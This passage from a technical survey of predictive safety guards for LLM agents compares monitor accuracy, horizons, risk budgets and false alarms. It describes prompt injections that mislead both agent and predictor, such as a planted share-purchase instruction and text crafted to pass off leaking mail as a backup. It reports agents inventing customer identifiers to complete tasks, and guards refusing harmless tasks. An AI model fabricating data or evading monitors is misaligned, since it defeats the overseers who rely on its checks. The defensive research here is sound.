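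SeerGuard predicts only one step, so its horizon is 1, and the paper does not separate short-term from long-term risks. However, some of its training labels account for what could happen later. In one example, a tap that allows apps from outside sources is labeled unsafe because a malicious app could follow. The same reasoning applies to the wider forwarding rule in the mail example.

Yu and colleagues trained the model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, on 148,000 examples of screen changes and safety judgments. They tested it on MobileSafetyBench, which has 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks. The paper's main table combines refusals and completions into weighted scores, and the rates below follow from those scores at two weights. The rate before each arrow is without a guard, and the rate after it is with SeerGuard.

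| Agent | High-risk tasks completed (%) | Low-risk tasks completed (%) | Low-risk tasks refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37 → 13 | 92 → 65 | 1 → 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 → 16 | 93 → 69 | 0 → 26 |
| Qwen3-VL | 43 → 13 | 42 → 34 | 0 → 17 |

SeerGuard prevented about two thirds of the harmful completions for each agent. With it, GPT-5.1 and Gemini each completed about a quarter fewer of the low-risk tasks, a larger loss than the paper's description of "minimal usability loss" suggests.

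The unmodified Qwen3-VL model was almost as good at preventing harm when used as the guard. The Qwen agent completed 14% of the high-risk tasks, compared with 13% under the trained guard, but refused 29% of the low-risk ones, compared with 17%. The additional training therefore mainly reduced false alarms.

Training a model only to predict screens did not make it better at detecting unsafe runs. On MobileRisk, a collection of 204 recorded phone runs, the unmodified model detected unsafe runs with an F1 score of 0.667. A version that other researchers had trained to predict screens, without safety examples, scored 0.594. SeerGuard's model, trained on both screen prediction and safety examples, scored 0.723. It also answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 72.7% for GPT-5.1 and 83.2% for people. Answering single questions is different from predicting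 a complete state, but the result gives little reason to expect 95% accuracy per step.

In measurements on six tasks, checking an action took about 1.7 seconds and 3,400 to 3,500 tokens. Over the whole benchmark, the average time per task fell from 3.49 to 3.35 minutes, because refused tasks end early.

### DreamGuard: a prediction without words

*DreamGuard* predicts the effect of an action without generating text. A language model with 4 billion parameters, which training leaves unchanged, converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A small recurrent network keeps a fixed-size summary, which it updates at every step, and predicts how the proposed action would change it. The computation needed for each check therefore doesn't grow with the length of the run.

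The network predicts only one step ahead, but one of its two scores is trained to rise before a hazard occurs. The first score estimates whether the proposed action is itself hazardous. The second, called prefix risk, estimates whether the run is approaching a hazard. Its training target is 1 for the hazardous step and the step before it, about 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 earlier than that. At run time, the guard averages prefix risk over recent steps and combines it with the first score, so that either can trigger an intervention.

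The developers use safe runs to set the two thresholds. They take the highest score at any step of each run, then set each threshold so that only a chosen share of safe runs would exceed it. This limits false alarms on similar runs but does not limit missed violations.

To test DreamGuard on long-horizon risk, the paper uses Dhodapkar and Pishori's SafetyDrift runs. DreamGuard flagged 96.3% of the unsafe test runs and 3.7% of the safe ones, which would correspond to 26 of 27 and 1 of 27. It intervened before the first hazardous step in the same share of unsafe runs, on average 3.63 steps early.

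These figures probably overstate how well DreamGuard predicts. It trained on other runs from the same collection, in which the type of task alone identifies 97% of the violations, and it receives the task as an input. Its warnings also came, on average, more than three steps ahead, although its training targets signal danger over only three steps. This would be expected of a guard that recognises risky kinds of task. Some of the hazards are also debatable. In one published example, DreamGuard interrupts an agent when it contacts the public Python package index while updating a vulnerable software package.

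The other three benchmarks mostly contain immediate hazards. DreamGuard used the same thresholds on them without retraining and caught 74% to 77% of the unsafe runs, but its false alarm rate ranged from 9.8% to 29.4%. On one of these benchmarks, ASSE-Security, scoring the current summary instead of the predicted one raised the false alarm rate from 9.8% to 25.4%. Predicting the next internal state therefore seems to help, at least for immediate hazards.

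In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, 48 tasks were unsafe and 52 were harmless.

| Guard | Unsafe cases handled safely | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 48 | 49 of 52 |
| SafePred | 20 of 48 | 35 of 52 |
| TS-Guard | 32 of 48 | 47 of 52 |
| DreamGuard | 35 of 48 | 47 of 52 |

TS-Guard is Mou and colleagues' guard, which uses no world model. DreamGuard's lead over it is three cases.

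The difference in speed is far larger. DreamGuard averaged about 0.025 seconds per call, whereas SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds on the same benchmarks. SafePred also caught only 37% of the unsafe SafetyDrift runs and raised false alarms on 44% of the safe ones. It was built to give advice and to work with graphical interfaces, so a test that scores only its warnings about tool calls puts it at a disadvantage.

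### When prediction becomes compulsory

All three papers evaluate their own guards. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* examines the general approach instead, using a direct judgment modelled on SafePred. It compares three degrees of reliance on prediction:

- **None:** the agent acts without a predictor.
- **Optional:** the agent can consult the predictor and may ignore the answer.
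- **Compulsory:** the guard checks every eligible action, and the agent has to revise any action the guard blocks.

Four models acted as agents, each with a copy of itself as the predictor. They carried out digital workflows in HarnessAudit, a benchmark with rules about tools, files and information flow, and simulated household tasks in IS-Bench. HarnessAudit scores run from 0 to 100, and each boundary breach lowers the safety score. Each cell lists the results for no, optional and compulsory prediction, in that order.

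| Agent | Workflow safety | Workflow completion | Household tasks completed safely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 73.4 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 84.4 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 24.2 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 70.1 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 20.0 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 62.5 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 84.2 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 28.9 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 75.1 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 83.3 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 22.0 → 26.0 |

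Compulsory checking improved workflow safety for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. It lowered completion by more than 8 points for GLM and almost 5 for GPT, but had little effect on the other two. In the household tasks, only Gemini clearly benefited.

Small differences in this table mean little. In the household tasks, GPT's rate of safe completion fell from 27.5% to 22.0% when it had access to an optional predictor, even though it never used it. Either random variation or the mere presence of the tool must have caused the drop. The study also ran Qwen without prediction three times on the workflows, as a baseline for different predictors, and its safety score varied between 76.8 and 78.8.

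When agents could choose whether to consult a predictor, doing so often changed their actions without making them safer. On the workflows, agents consulted it in 25% to 47% of runs and changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations. The recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was between 0% and 20%.

Compulsory checking raised the average number of tokens per workflow from about 135,000 to 850,000, a factor of 6.31. In the household tasks, the number rose from about 45,000 to 141,000, a factor of 3.15. The totals include the agent's revisions as well as the predictor's calls, and both models must reread the history each time.

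### Predicting the third or the sixth action

The study then tested how well seven models could predict risk on recorded runs. The models assessed the current action and later ones, up to the sixth action in the workflows and the third in the household tasks. They made some predictions directly and others from an imagined continuation of the run.

Several models had much lower recall, the share of risky cases a model detects, after the first step, even when their overall accuracy stayed about the same. The study plots recall as curves without printing the values. For Qwen3.5-27B on the workflows, recall at every later step was below its first-step value, whichever rules and prediction method the study used. But recall stayed fairly stable for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agent environments, when it made direct judgments, and some household curves recovered at the third step.

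Imagined continuations had no consistent advantage over direct judgments. For Qwen3.5-27B with the full rules, they gave higher accuracy at the sixth step but lower recall, so a developer who compared only accuracy would choose the method that misses more violations.

However, these results do not measure performance on a reachability check, because the label for horizon h covers only the h-th action in the recorded run, not all actions up to it. Suppose an agent reads a report, drafts a summary, publishes private details in step 3 and confirms the publication in step 4. The label is "risky" at h = 3 and "not risky" at h = 4, although a violation has occurred within four steps. A model that predicts the publication in step 4 is wrong at both horizons, but it would have given a guard with H = 4 the correct warning.

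The recorded run is also only one of many possible continuations. A predictor may correctly predict that an action makes a violation likely and still score lower because the agent happened to take a harmless path. Recall for "a violation within H steps" could therefore be much higher than these curves suggest, but the study did not measure it.

### Corrupted and verified predictions

The study tested whether agents use the content of a prediction by altering the feedback in five ways while keeping the check compulsory. Four alterations removed the explanation, damaged it, or replaced it with irrelevant text or filler. The fifth reversed the whole prediction, so that the guard blocked actions it had predicted were safe and allowed those it had predicted were risky. In a further test, the study ran each proposed action in a sandbox and used the observed result instead of a prediction.

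The table gives the workflow safety score followed by the completion score.

| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

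Qwen's safety score rose to 88.6 and its completion score fell to 71.9 when the explanation was replaced with irrelevant text. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* takes such results as evidence that safety gains don't depend on faithful use of the prediction. But the four alterations to the explanation kept the original verdict, so the guard could still block an action it rated as risky. The result shows that a correct verdict can protect an agent that doesn't know the reason for it. The lower completion score suggests that the agent uses the explanation mainly to find a permitted way to finish the task. Gemini's safety and completion scores both fell when its explanation was missing, irrelevant or damaged.

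Reversing the prediction produced the highest safety scores because the agents got almost nothing done, much as with ProbGuard's strictest setting.

For Qwen and GLM, executing the action in a sandbox gave about the same safety as predicting its result, so errors in one-step prediction probably did not limit these agents. For Gemini, execution raised the safety score by 10 points without reducing completion. All three agents still committed violations. The study attributes these to the agents failing to use the evidence in later decisions, but a test that executes only the proposed action has a horizon of 1, so it would miss delayed harm even if the agents used the evidence.

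In one household run, a guard blocked a dangerous action and then allowed it, although the danger had not changed. A robot had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The guard blocked the pouring and advised the robot to switch off the strip. The simulator did not allow this, so the robot proposed pouring again. The predictor's output still described the strip as live but now rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the guard let the robot pour. An exact check would have computed the same risk for the same state and action both times.

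### Text that misleads the predictor as well

A predictor must read the same web page or message as the agent, so a prompt injection reaches both. Yu and colleagues describe a phone task in which a note contains an instruction to buy 100 shares of a company. The agent proposed opening a trading app, and the unmodified Qwen3-VL guard labelled this safe because it misattributed the instruction to the user. The specially trained version identified that the instruction did not come from the user and blocked the action. Chen and colleagues also report that a main weakness of SafePred is failing to separate adversarial text from harmless context.

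A second model adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a certain kind of attack misleads the agent in 10% of cases and the predictor in 10%. If the failures are independent, the attack misleads both in 1% of cases. If the agent and predictor are copies of the same model and the same texts mislead them, that figure can be as high as 10%.

An attacker who knows about the predictor can also write text to mislead it, such as a claim that the forwarding address belongs to the company's backup service. The predictor then predicts a harmless backup. The injections in the benchmarks above target the agent, so the reported detection rates may not hold against text written for the predictor.

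### Why the positive and critical results differ

Despite their contrasting titles, both studies found safety gains. Compulsory checks improved workflow safety for every agent in the critical study, and SafePred's gains were also largest against immediate violations. The results differ mainly in task completion, which rose with SafePred but stayed the same or fell with compulsory checks in the critical study.

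Several differences in setup could explain this. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older model, and gave it advice from a stronger one. On its own, GPT-4o completed only 22% of the OS-Harm tasks. The agents in the critical study were newer, already had completion scores above 80 on the workflows, and by default received advice from copies of themselves. The critical study also had no step for revising the agent's plan. When Chen and colleagues removed that step from SafePred, completion on the long-term tasks fell to 20.5%, slightly below the rate without any guard.

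There is little evidence that language models can predict delayed harm. SafePred's evidence comes from three tasks, and DreamGuard's comes from a benchmark that can nearly be solved by knowing only the type of task. The evidence against this ability is indirect, because a model whose recall falls for one exact later action might still catch a violation somewhere within the horizon.

Until better tests exist, a developer can limit the damage from wrong predictions by letting the world model refuse additional actions but never override an exact check's refusals. If the model misses a harmful consequence, the agent is no less safe than with the exact check alone, provided that refusing is harmless. A false alarm leaves part of a task undone. If the model's approval could override a rule against outside forwarding addresses, a single persuasive message could remove that protection.

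## How far ahead should the check look, and what should follow a warning?

A guard ignores any violation after step H, whether it computes risk exactly, estimates it by sampling or asks a language model for a prediction. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the example of a robot that looks two squares ahead. It avoids a vat of acid within that distance, but steps onto a conveyor belt that leads to a second vat further away. When the second vat comes within two squares, the robot can no longer escape it.

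### Covering the whole task, or checking again at every step

The simplest remedy is to make H as long as the task, as Baheri and Wei do for tasks of 10 and 16 steps. This takes more computation and still misses any effect that occurs after the task ends. If the mail assistant creates its forwarding rule in the last step, the check ends before any mail can leak.

A long horizon also makes a fixed limit harder to use. Suppose again that the mail server misdelivers a private message with probability 0.001 per step, whatever the assistant does. The probability of at least one misdelivery within H steps exceeds 0.05 once H reaches 52, so a guard with a limit of 0.05 then rejects every action, including halting.

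Alternatively, the guard can keep a short horizon and repeat the check before every action. This works if each danger falls within the horizon while the agent can still avoid it. The horizon must therefore cover the longest delay between the last chance to prevent a harm by refusing an action and the harm itself, however long the task is. For example, the mail server that activates a rule two steps after its creation requires H = 4. An engineer can look up some of these delays, such as the schedule of a nightly job, but nobody knows all of them.

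### Ending every path in a safe stop

Instead of using a longer horizon, the guard can add a condition on how the path ends. It permits an action only if the agent can then reach, within H steps and without a violation, a state where it can stop safely. The robot of Hafez and colleagues follows this rule by accepting only plans that end in a full stop.

This protection depends on knowing in which states the agent can stop safely. In the mail example, stopping is safe only before the assistant creates the rule. The table gives the probability of a leak after that point.

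| What the assistant does next | Within 1 step | Within 4 steps | Within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Removes the rule, then halts | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

This assistant's emergency procedure therefore has two actions in a fixed order, and a guard that can only refuse or halt cannot carry out the first.

A correct list of safe stops solves the problem of the delayed mail server. Once the agent has created a rule that it can't cancel, no later state has a safe stop, so the guard blocks the agent from creating such a rule even at H = 1.

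The condition also makes the guard permit more as the horizon grows, because the agent has more time to reach a safe stop, whereas without the condition a longer horizon reveals more dangers and makes the guard stricter. Suppose an agent has to convert a database in six steps, and halting halfway leaves the records unreadable. A guard with H = 4 blocks the first step because it finds no safe stop within four steps, but one with H = 6 permits it.

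### Estimating the risk beyond the horizon

Before tool-using language models became common, reinforcement learning researchers tried another remedy, training a neural network to estimate the risk that remains when the lookahead ends. An earlier method, latent shielding, had extended the horizon to 15 steps, compared with 5 for Giacobbe and Kroening's emulator. It simulated the future in the compressed internal states of a learned world model, which takes much less computation than running the game. Extending the horizon further this way is difficult because the model's errors accumulate.

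The shield that Goodall and Belardinelli built also simulates 15 steps, but it assesses actions over 30:

1. It simulates 512 runs that start with the proposed action and continue with the agent's usual choices.
2. It adds up the cost of each run. A violation at step t costs γ^(t−1) × C, where C is a fixed penalty and γ is slightly below 1, so later violations cost less.
3. Two networks, called safety critics, estimate the cost still to come after the simulated steps. The shield adds the lower estimate, because such networks tend to overestimate.
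4. A run counts as safe if its total is below γ^29 × C, the cost of a single violation at step 30.
5. If at least 99% of the runs are safe, the shield permits the action. Otherwise, a second policy, trained only to avoid violations, chooses the action.

The 99% combines a risk limit of 0.1 with a margin of 0.09 for estimation error.

In all five Atari games tested, the shield reduced violations during training compared with the same learning method without a shield. Violations fell from about 427,000 to 11,000 in Kung Fu Master, but only from 168,000 to 132,000 in Enduro. Each result comes from a single training run. The comparison also doesn't include a version without the critics, so it doesn't show how much the extra 15 steps contributed.

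A critic is a weaker check than a simulated step because it estimates an average. With γ = 0.99, the threshold in step 4 is about 0.75 × C. If half of all continuations from the final state lead straight to a violation, the expected cost is about 0.5 × C, so the run still counts as safe. The critics also estimate costs only for the agent whose behaviour they were trained on. *DreamGuard* applies a related idea to language-model agents with its prefix-risk score, which is trained to rise before a hazard.

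### Many acceptable risks add up

None of these remedies limits the risk over a whole run if the guard allows some risk at each step. If each of 100 actions independently carries a 5% risk, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If the risks depend on each other, that probability can be anything from 5%, when one hidden fact decides all 100 outcomes, to 100%.

The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). A developer who wants to keep the total risk across the 100 actions below 5% can therefore keep the risk of each action below 0.05%, whether or not the risks are independent.

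The results of overlapping checks, however, should not be added together. With H = 5, a possible violation at step 10 appears in the checks at steps 6 to 10, so adding them would count it five times. Heck and colleagues avoid this by counting only how much each action raises the lowest risk still achievable, and they weight each increase by the probability of reaching that point.

In the mail example, creating the rule raises the lowest achievable risk from 0 to 0.20, which uses 0.20 of the risk budget. Leaving the rule active for one step raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.36 and uses another 0.16. A second delay uses 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.128, because the chance of getting that far without a leak is 0.8. After a third delay, the total used is 0.59, which equals the risk of four exposed steps. With a budget of 0.30, the guard would let the assistant create the rule but then require it to remove the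 rule at once.

The tally matches the true risk here because only one path avoids a leak. When chance can send a run along several harmless paths, the guard counts the risk along only one of them, and the total over all paths can exceed the budget, so the optimistic shield described earlier gives no firm limit.

Heck and colleagues build a shield from logged decisions to enforce a firm limit on risk. The shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. A program then considers the logged decisions one at a time and permits each only if the riskiest agent that could then pass the shield would stay within the limit. The program can also learn while the shield is in use, but only between runs, because updates during a run can let unsafe agents through.

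In a simulated drone delivery with a risk limit of 0.2, this shield permitted 66% of a reckless agent's actions at a total risk of 0.200, while a classical shield permitted 21%. A shield that limited only the added risk of each step permitted every action, and the total risk reached 0.240. In another model, the same kind of shield allowed a risk of 0.479 when the limit was 0.01. All these shields need a complete model of the environment, which a tool-using agent rarely has.

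### Keeping a ledger for an agent

Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, describes a risk budget that doesn't require a complete model. It is meant for agents that start other agents, but the accounting also works for one. Before each irreversible action i, the guard sets an allowance aᵢ that is at least as high as the probability of harm, given everything known so far. It approves actions only while the allowances add up to no more than a budget δ. The union bound then gives:

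P(any harm) ≤ a₁ + a₂ + … ≤ δ

With δ = 0.05, the guard can approve 50 actions with an allowance of 0.001 each. Work in a sandbox uses none of this allowance, provided the sandbox prevents the harm. An action's allowance must also cover all its later effects, so a forwarding rule that nobody is certain to remove would need an allowance close to 1.

The condition "given everything known so far" is difficult to meet. Suppose half of all proposed actions are harmless and half carry a risk of 0.02. A monitor that rates each at 0.01 is correct on average. But if the agent requests approval mostly for the risky half, the real risk per approved action approaches 0.02, while the ledger still records 0.01. Wang therefore does not accept a learned monitor's score alone as grounds for an allowance.

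*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) points out that the union bound gives the same total however the budget is split across steps. A developer can therefore reserve more of the budget for the steps where the agent needs it without changing the guarantee.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested a shared budget on language-model agents. The guard samples several possible results of a proposed action, scores the danger of each, and averages the worst scores, giving the highest the most weight. If this average exceeds the remaining budget, the agent has to choose another action. When the budget is used up, the run stops. With Llama 3 70B as the agent, the success rate of attacks hidden in tool results fell from 45.5% to 14.0%, and that of attacks in the user's prompt fell from 87.8% to 43.5%. The scores come from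 fixed rules and a language model, so the budget limits a number of points rather than the probability of harm, which can remain high, as the remaining attacks show.

The same arithmetic applies when a developer combines several guards. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate layers for the user's intent and policies, the state of the environment, and physical execution. If the layers meet their requirements with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three do so with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. For example, if each layer's probability is 0.99, the combined probability is at least 0.97. Multiplying the layers' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier layers having succeeded, gives a more precise figure.

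Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities reliably for language-model agents. Standard sampling bounds assume independence, but the steps in a log depend on one another, and the uncertainty grows with each layer. Layers that rely on the same language model may also fail together.

### Five responses to a warning

Once the estimated risk is too high, the guard can respond in several ways:

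- **Block the action.** This is enough when doing nothing is safe.
- **Ask the model again.** The guard returns the reason for the refusal, and the agent proposes something else. This is cheap, but the agent may repeat the call or reword it until it passes.
- **Replan.** The agent revises all remaining steps, or the guard shows it which steps are still permitted, as Soteria does. This helps when the obstacle affects the rest of the task.
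- **Ask a person.** A person may know things that the guard cannot observe, such as whether the outside address belongs to the user's accountant. But any harm already in motion continues during the wait.
- **Halt the run.** This needs a safe stop, and it abandons the task.

If the mail assistant proposes a forwarding rule, the guard can block it and ask the user. If the rule is already active, the guard should have it removed before asking anyone.

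The response to a warning affects how much work the agent finishes. With ProbGuard, agents completed far more tasks when they were re-prompted than when they were halted. One of the agents tested with Baheri and Wei's guard completed more tasks with the guard than without it. A study of weaker agents found much less benefit.

### The Verifier Tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the airline and shop tasks of τ-bench. It compared a plain agent with two versions that plan each step and submit every proposed action to a verifier. One verifier applies general checks, and the other also receives explicit policy rules. The same model is used for all the roles. After a rejection, the agent receives the reason and can try again. If the verifier rejects three proposals in a turn, the software executes the last one anyway. The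 verifier assesses only the pending action, so H = 1. The "horizon" in the paper's subtitle refers to the length of the conversation.

A task counts as safely completed if the final database is correct and an audit finds no violation, such as changing a booking before verifying the customer's identity. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed, then the percentage completed safely, over three runs.

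| Model and tasks | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 0.0 | 25.3 / 0.7 | 23.3 / 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 0.7 | 26.0 / 5.3 | 25.3 / 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 4.4 | 5.5 / 2.9 |

The verifier intercepted up to 94.1% of non-compliant proposals (with GPT-OSS-20B in the shop), but safe completion exceeded 5% in only one setting. The versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent, and the "tax" in the title refers to this increase.

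Sah and colleagues give two main reasons. The agents rarely found a permitted way to finish after a rejection, and they often invented customer or order numbers instead of asking for them. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent completed the task.

The first reason explains less than it seems to. Safe completion was already close to zero without a verifier, and overall completion hardly changed when the verifier was added. Runs with a verifier rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. A rejection therefore made little difference to agents that failed most tasks anyway. GPT-OSS-20B's zero recovery rate from safety rejections in the shop is based on three cases.

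The invented numbers matter more, appearing in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop runs. The verifier's published instructions require it to approve every customer-search tool, because the agent needs these tools to establish identity, so a verifier that follows them lets the John Doe lookup through. The interception rate of 94.1% therefore probably leaves out much of what the audit later counted as a violation. Executing the third rejected proposal was not the main cause, since it happened in only 28 runs.

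As a remedy, Sah and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a program that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result. The program checks only the next state, using a record of earlier results.

The results don't show that checking actions prevents agents from completing tasks safely. On ordinary shop tasks from the same benchmark, Qwen3-32B completed 53% within the policy under Agent-C, although Kamath and colleagues used their own definition of compliance. Sah and colleagues also note that much larger models may respond differently to a rejection. Some rejections in their study did work as intended. After the verifier blocked a refund that the airline's policy forbids, one agent explained the rule and passed the customer to a human employee, which was the correct outcome. The study's main lesson for other agents is that the number of blocked actions is a poor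 measure of how safely they complete tasks.

### Thresholds, false alarms and rare dangers

The guard also needs a threshold at which it responds. A lower threshold catches more dangerous actions but interrupts more harmless ones. The fraction of its warnings that are correct depends on the base rate, the share of actions that are dangerous.

The following numbers are invented. Of 10,000 proposed actions, 100 are dangerous.

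| Threshold | Dangerous actions caught | False alarms | Correct warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 9% |
| Medium | 80 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 29% |
| High | 50 of 100 | 20 of 9,900 | 71% |

If only 10 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, the same guard at the medium threshold would catch 8 of them and raise about 200 false alarms. Only about 4% of its warnings would be correct, so a reviewer would have little reason to read each new one carefully.

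Published results show the same effect. *StepShield* (2026) reports a language-model judge that caught 95.4% of rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. With 8.1% of cases rogue, 60% of its warnings were correct. If only 1% of cases were rogue, 15% of its warnings would be correct. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested how well language models predict malicious behaviour, assuming that 8% of cases are malicious. No model caught at least three quarters of the malicious cases while keeping at least 70% of its warnings correct.

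False alarms also accumulate over a run. At the medium threshold, the guard flags 2% of harmless actions. If these errors are independent, a harmless run of 50 actions has a 64% chance of at least one interruption. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore defines the false alarm rate as the share of safe sequences in which the monitor raises any alarm.

A developer can set a maximum false alarm rate and choose the threshold that catches the most violations within it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) recommends this over comparing monitors by AUROC, a common score that averages over all thresholds, including those nobody would use. However, the limit may prevent a monitor from raising any alarms. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which predicts task failures, set its thresholds for a false alarm rate of 10%, and the monitor raised no alarms in 25 of 48 experimental runs. On τ²-bench,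 however, one configuration caught 83.7% of failures with a false alarm rate of 8.8%.

Whether a false alarm rate is acceptable depends on how much the response disrupts the task. *RESCUE* (2026) calculated the acceptable rate for simulated robots that stop and start over after an alarm. For one robot policy, the monitor detected 87.9% of failures but also interrupted 7.25% of successful runs, and resetting was worthwhile only if that second figure was at most 1.01%. Even if the monitor had detected every failure and raised all its alarms in the first step, resetting would have been worthwhile only with a false alarm rate of at most about 3%.

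A failed robot task mostly wastes time, whereas leaked mail may do lasting damage. At the medium threshold in the invented example, there are about 2.5 false alarms for every correct warning, so a response is worthwhile if preventing one violation matters more than avoiding 2.5 needless interruptions. This is easily true of a second automated check, but less so of a halt that discards an hour of work. The guard can therefore run an action in a sandbox when it crosses the low threshold, and interrupt a person only if the action also looks dangerous there.
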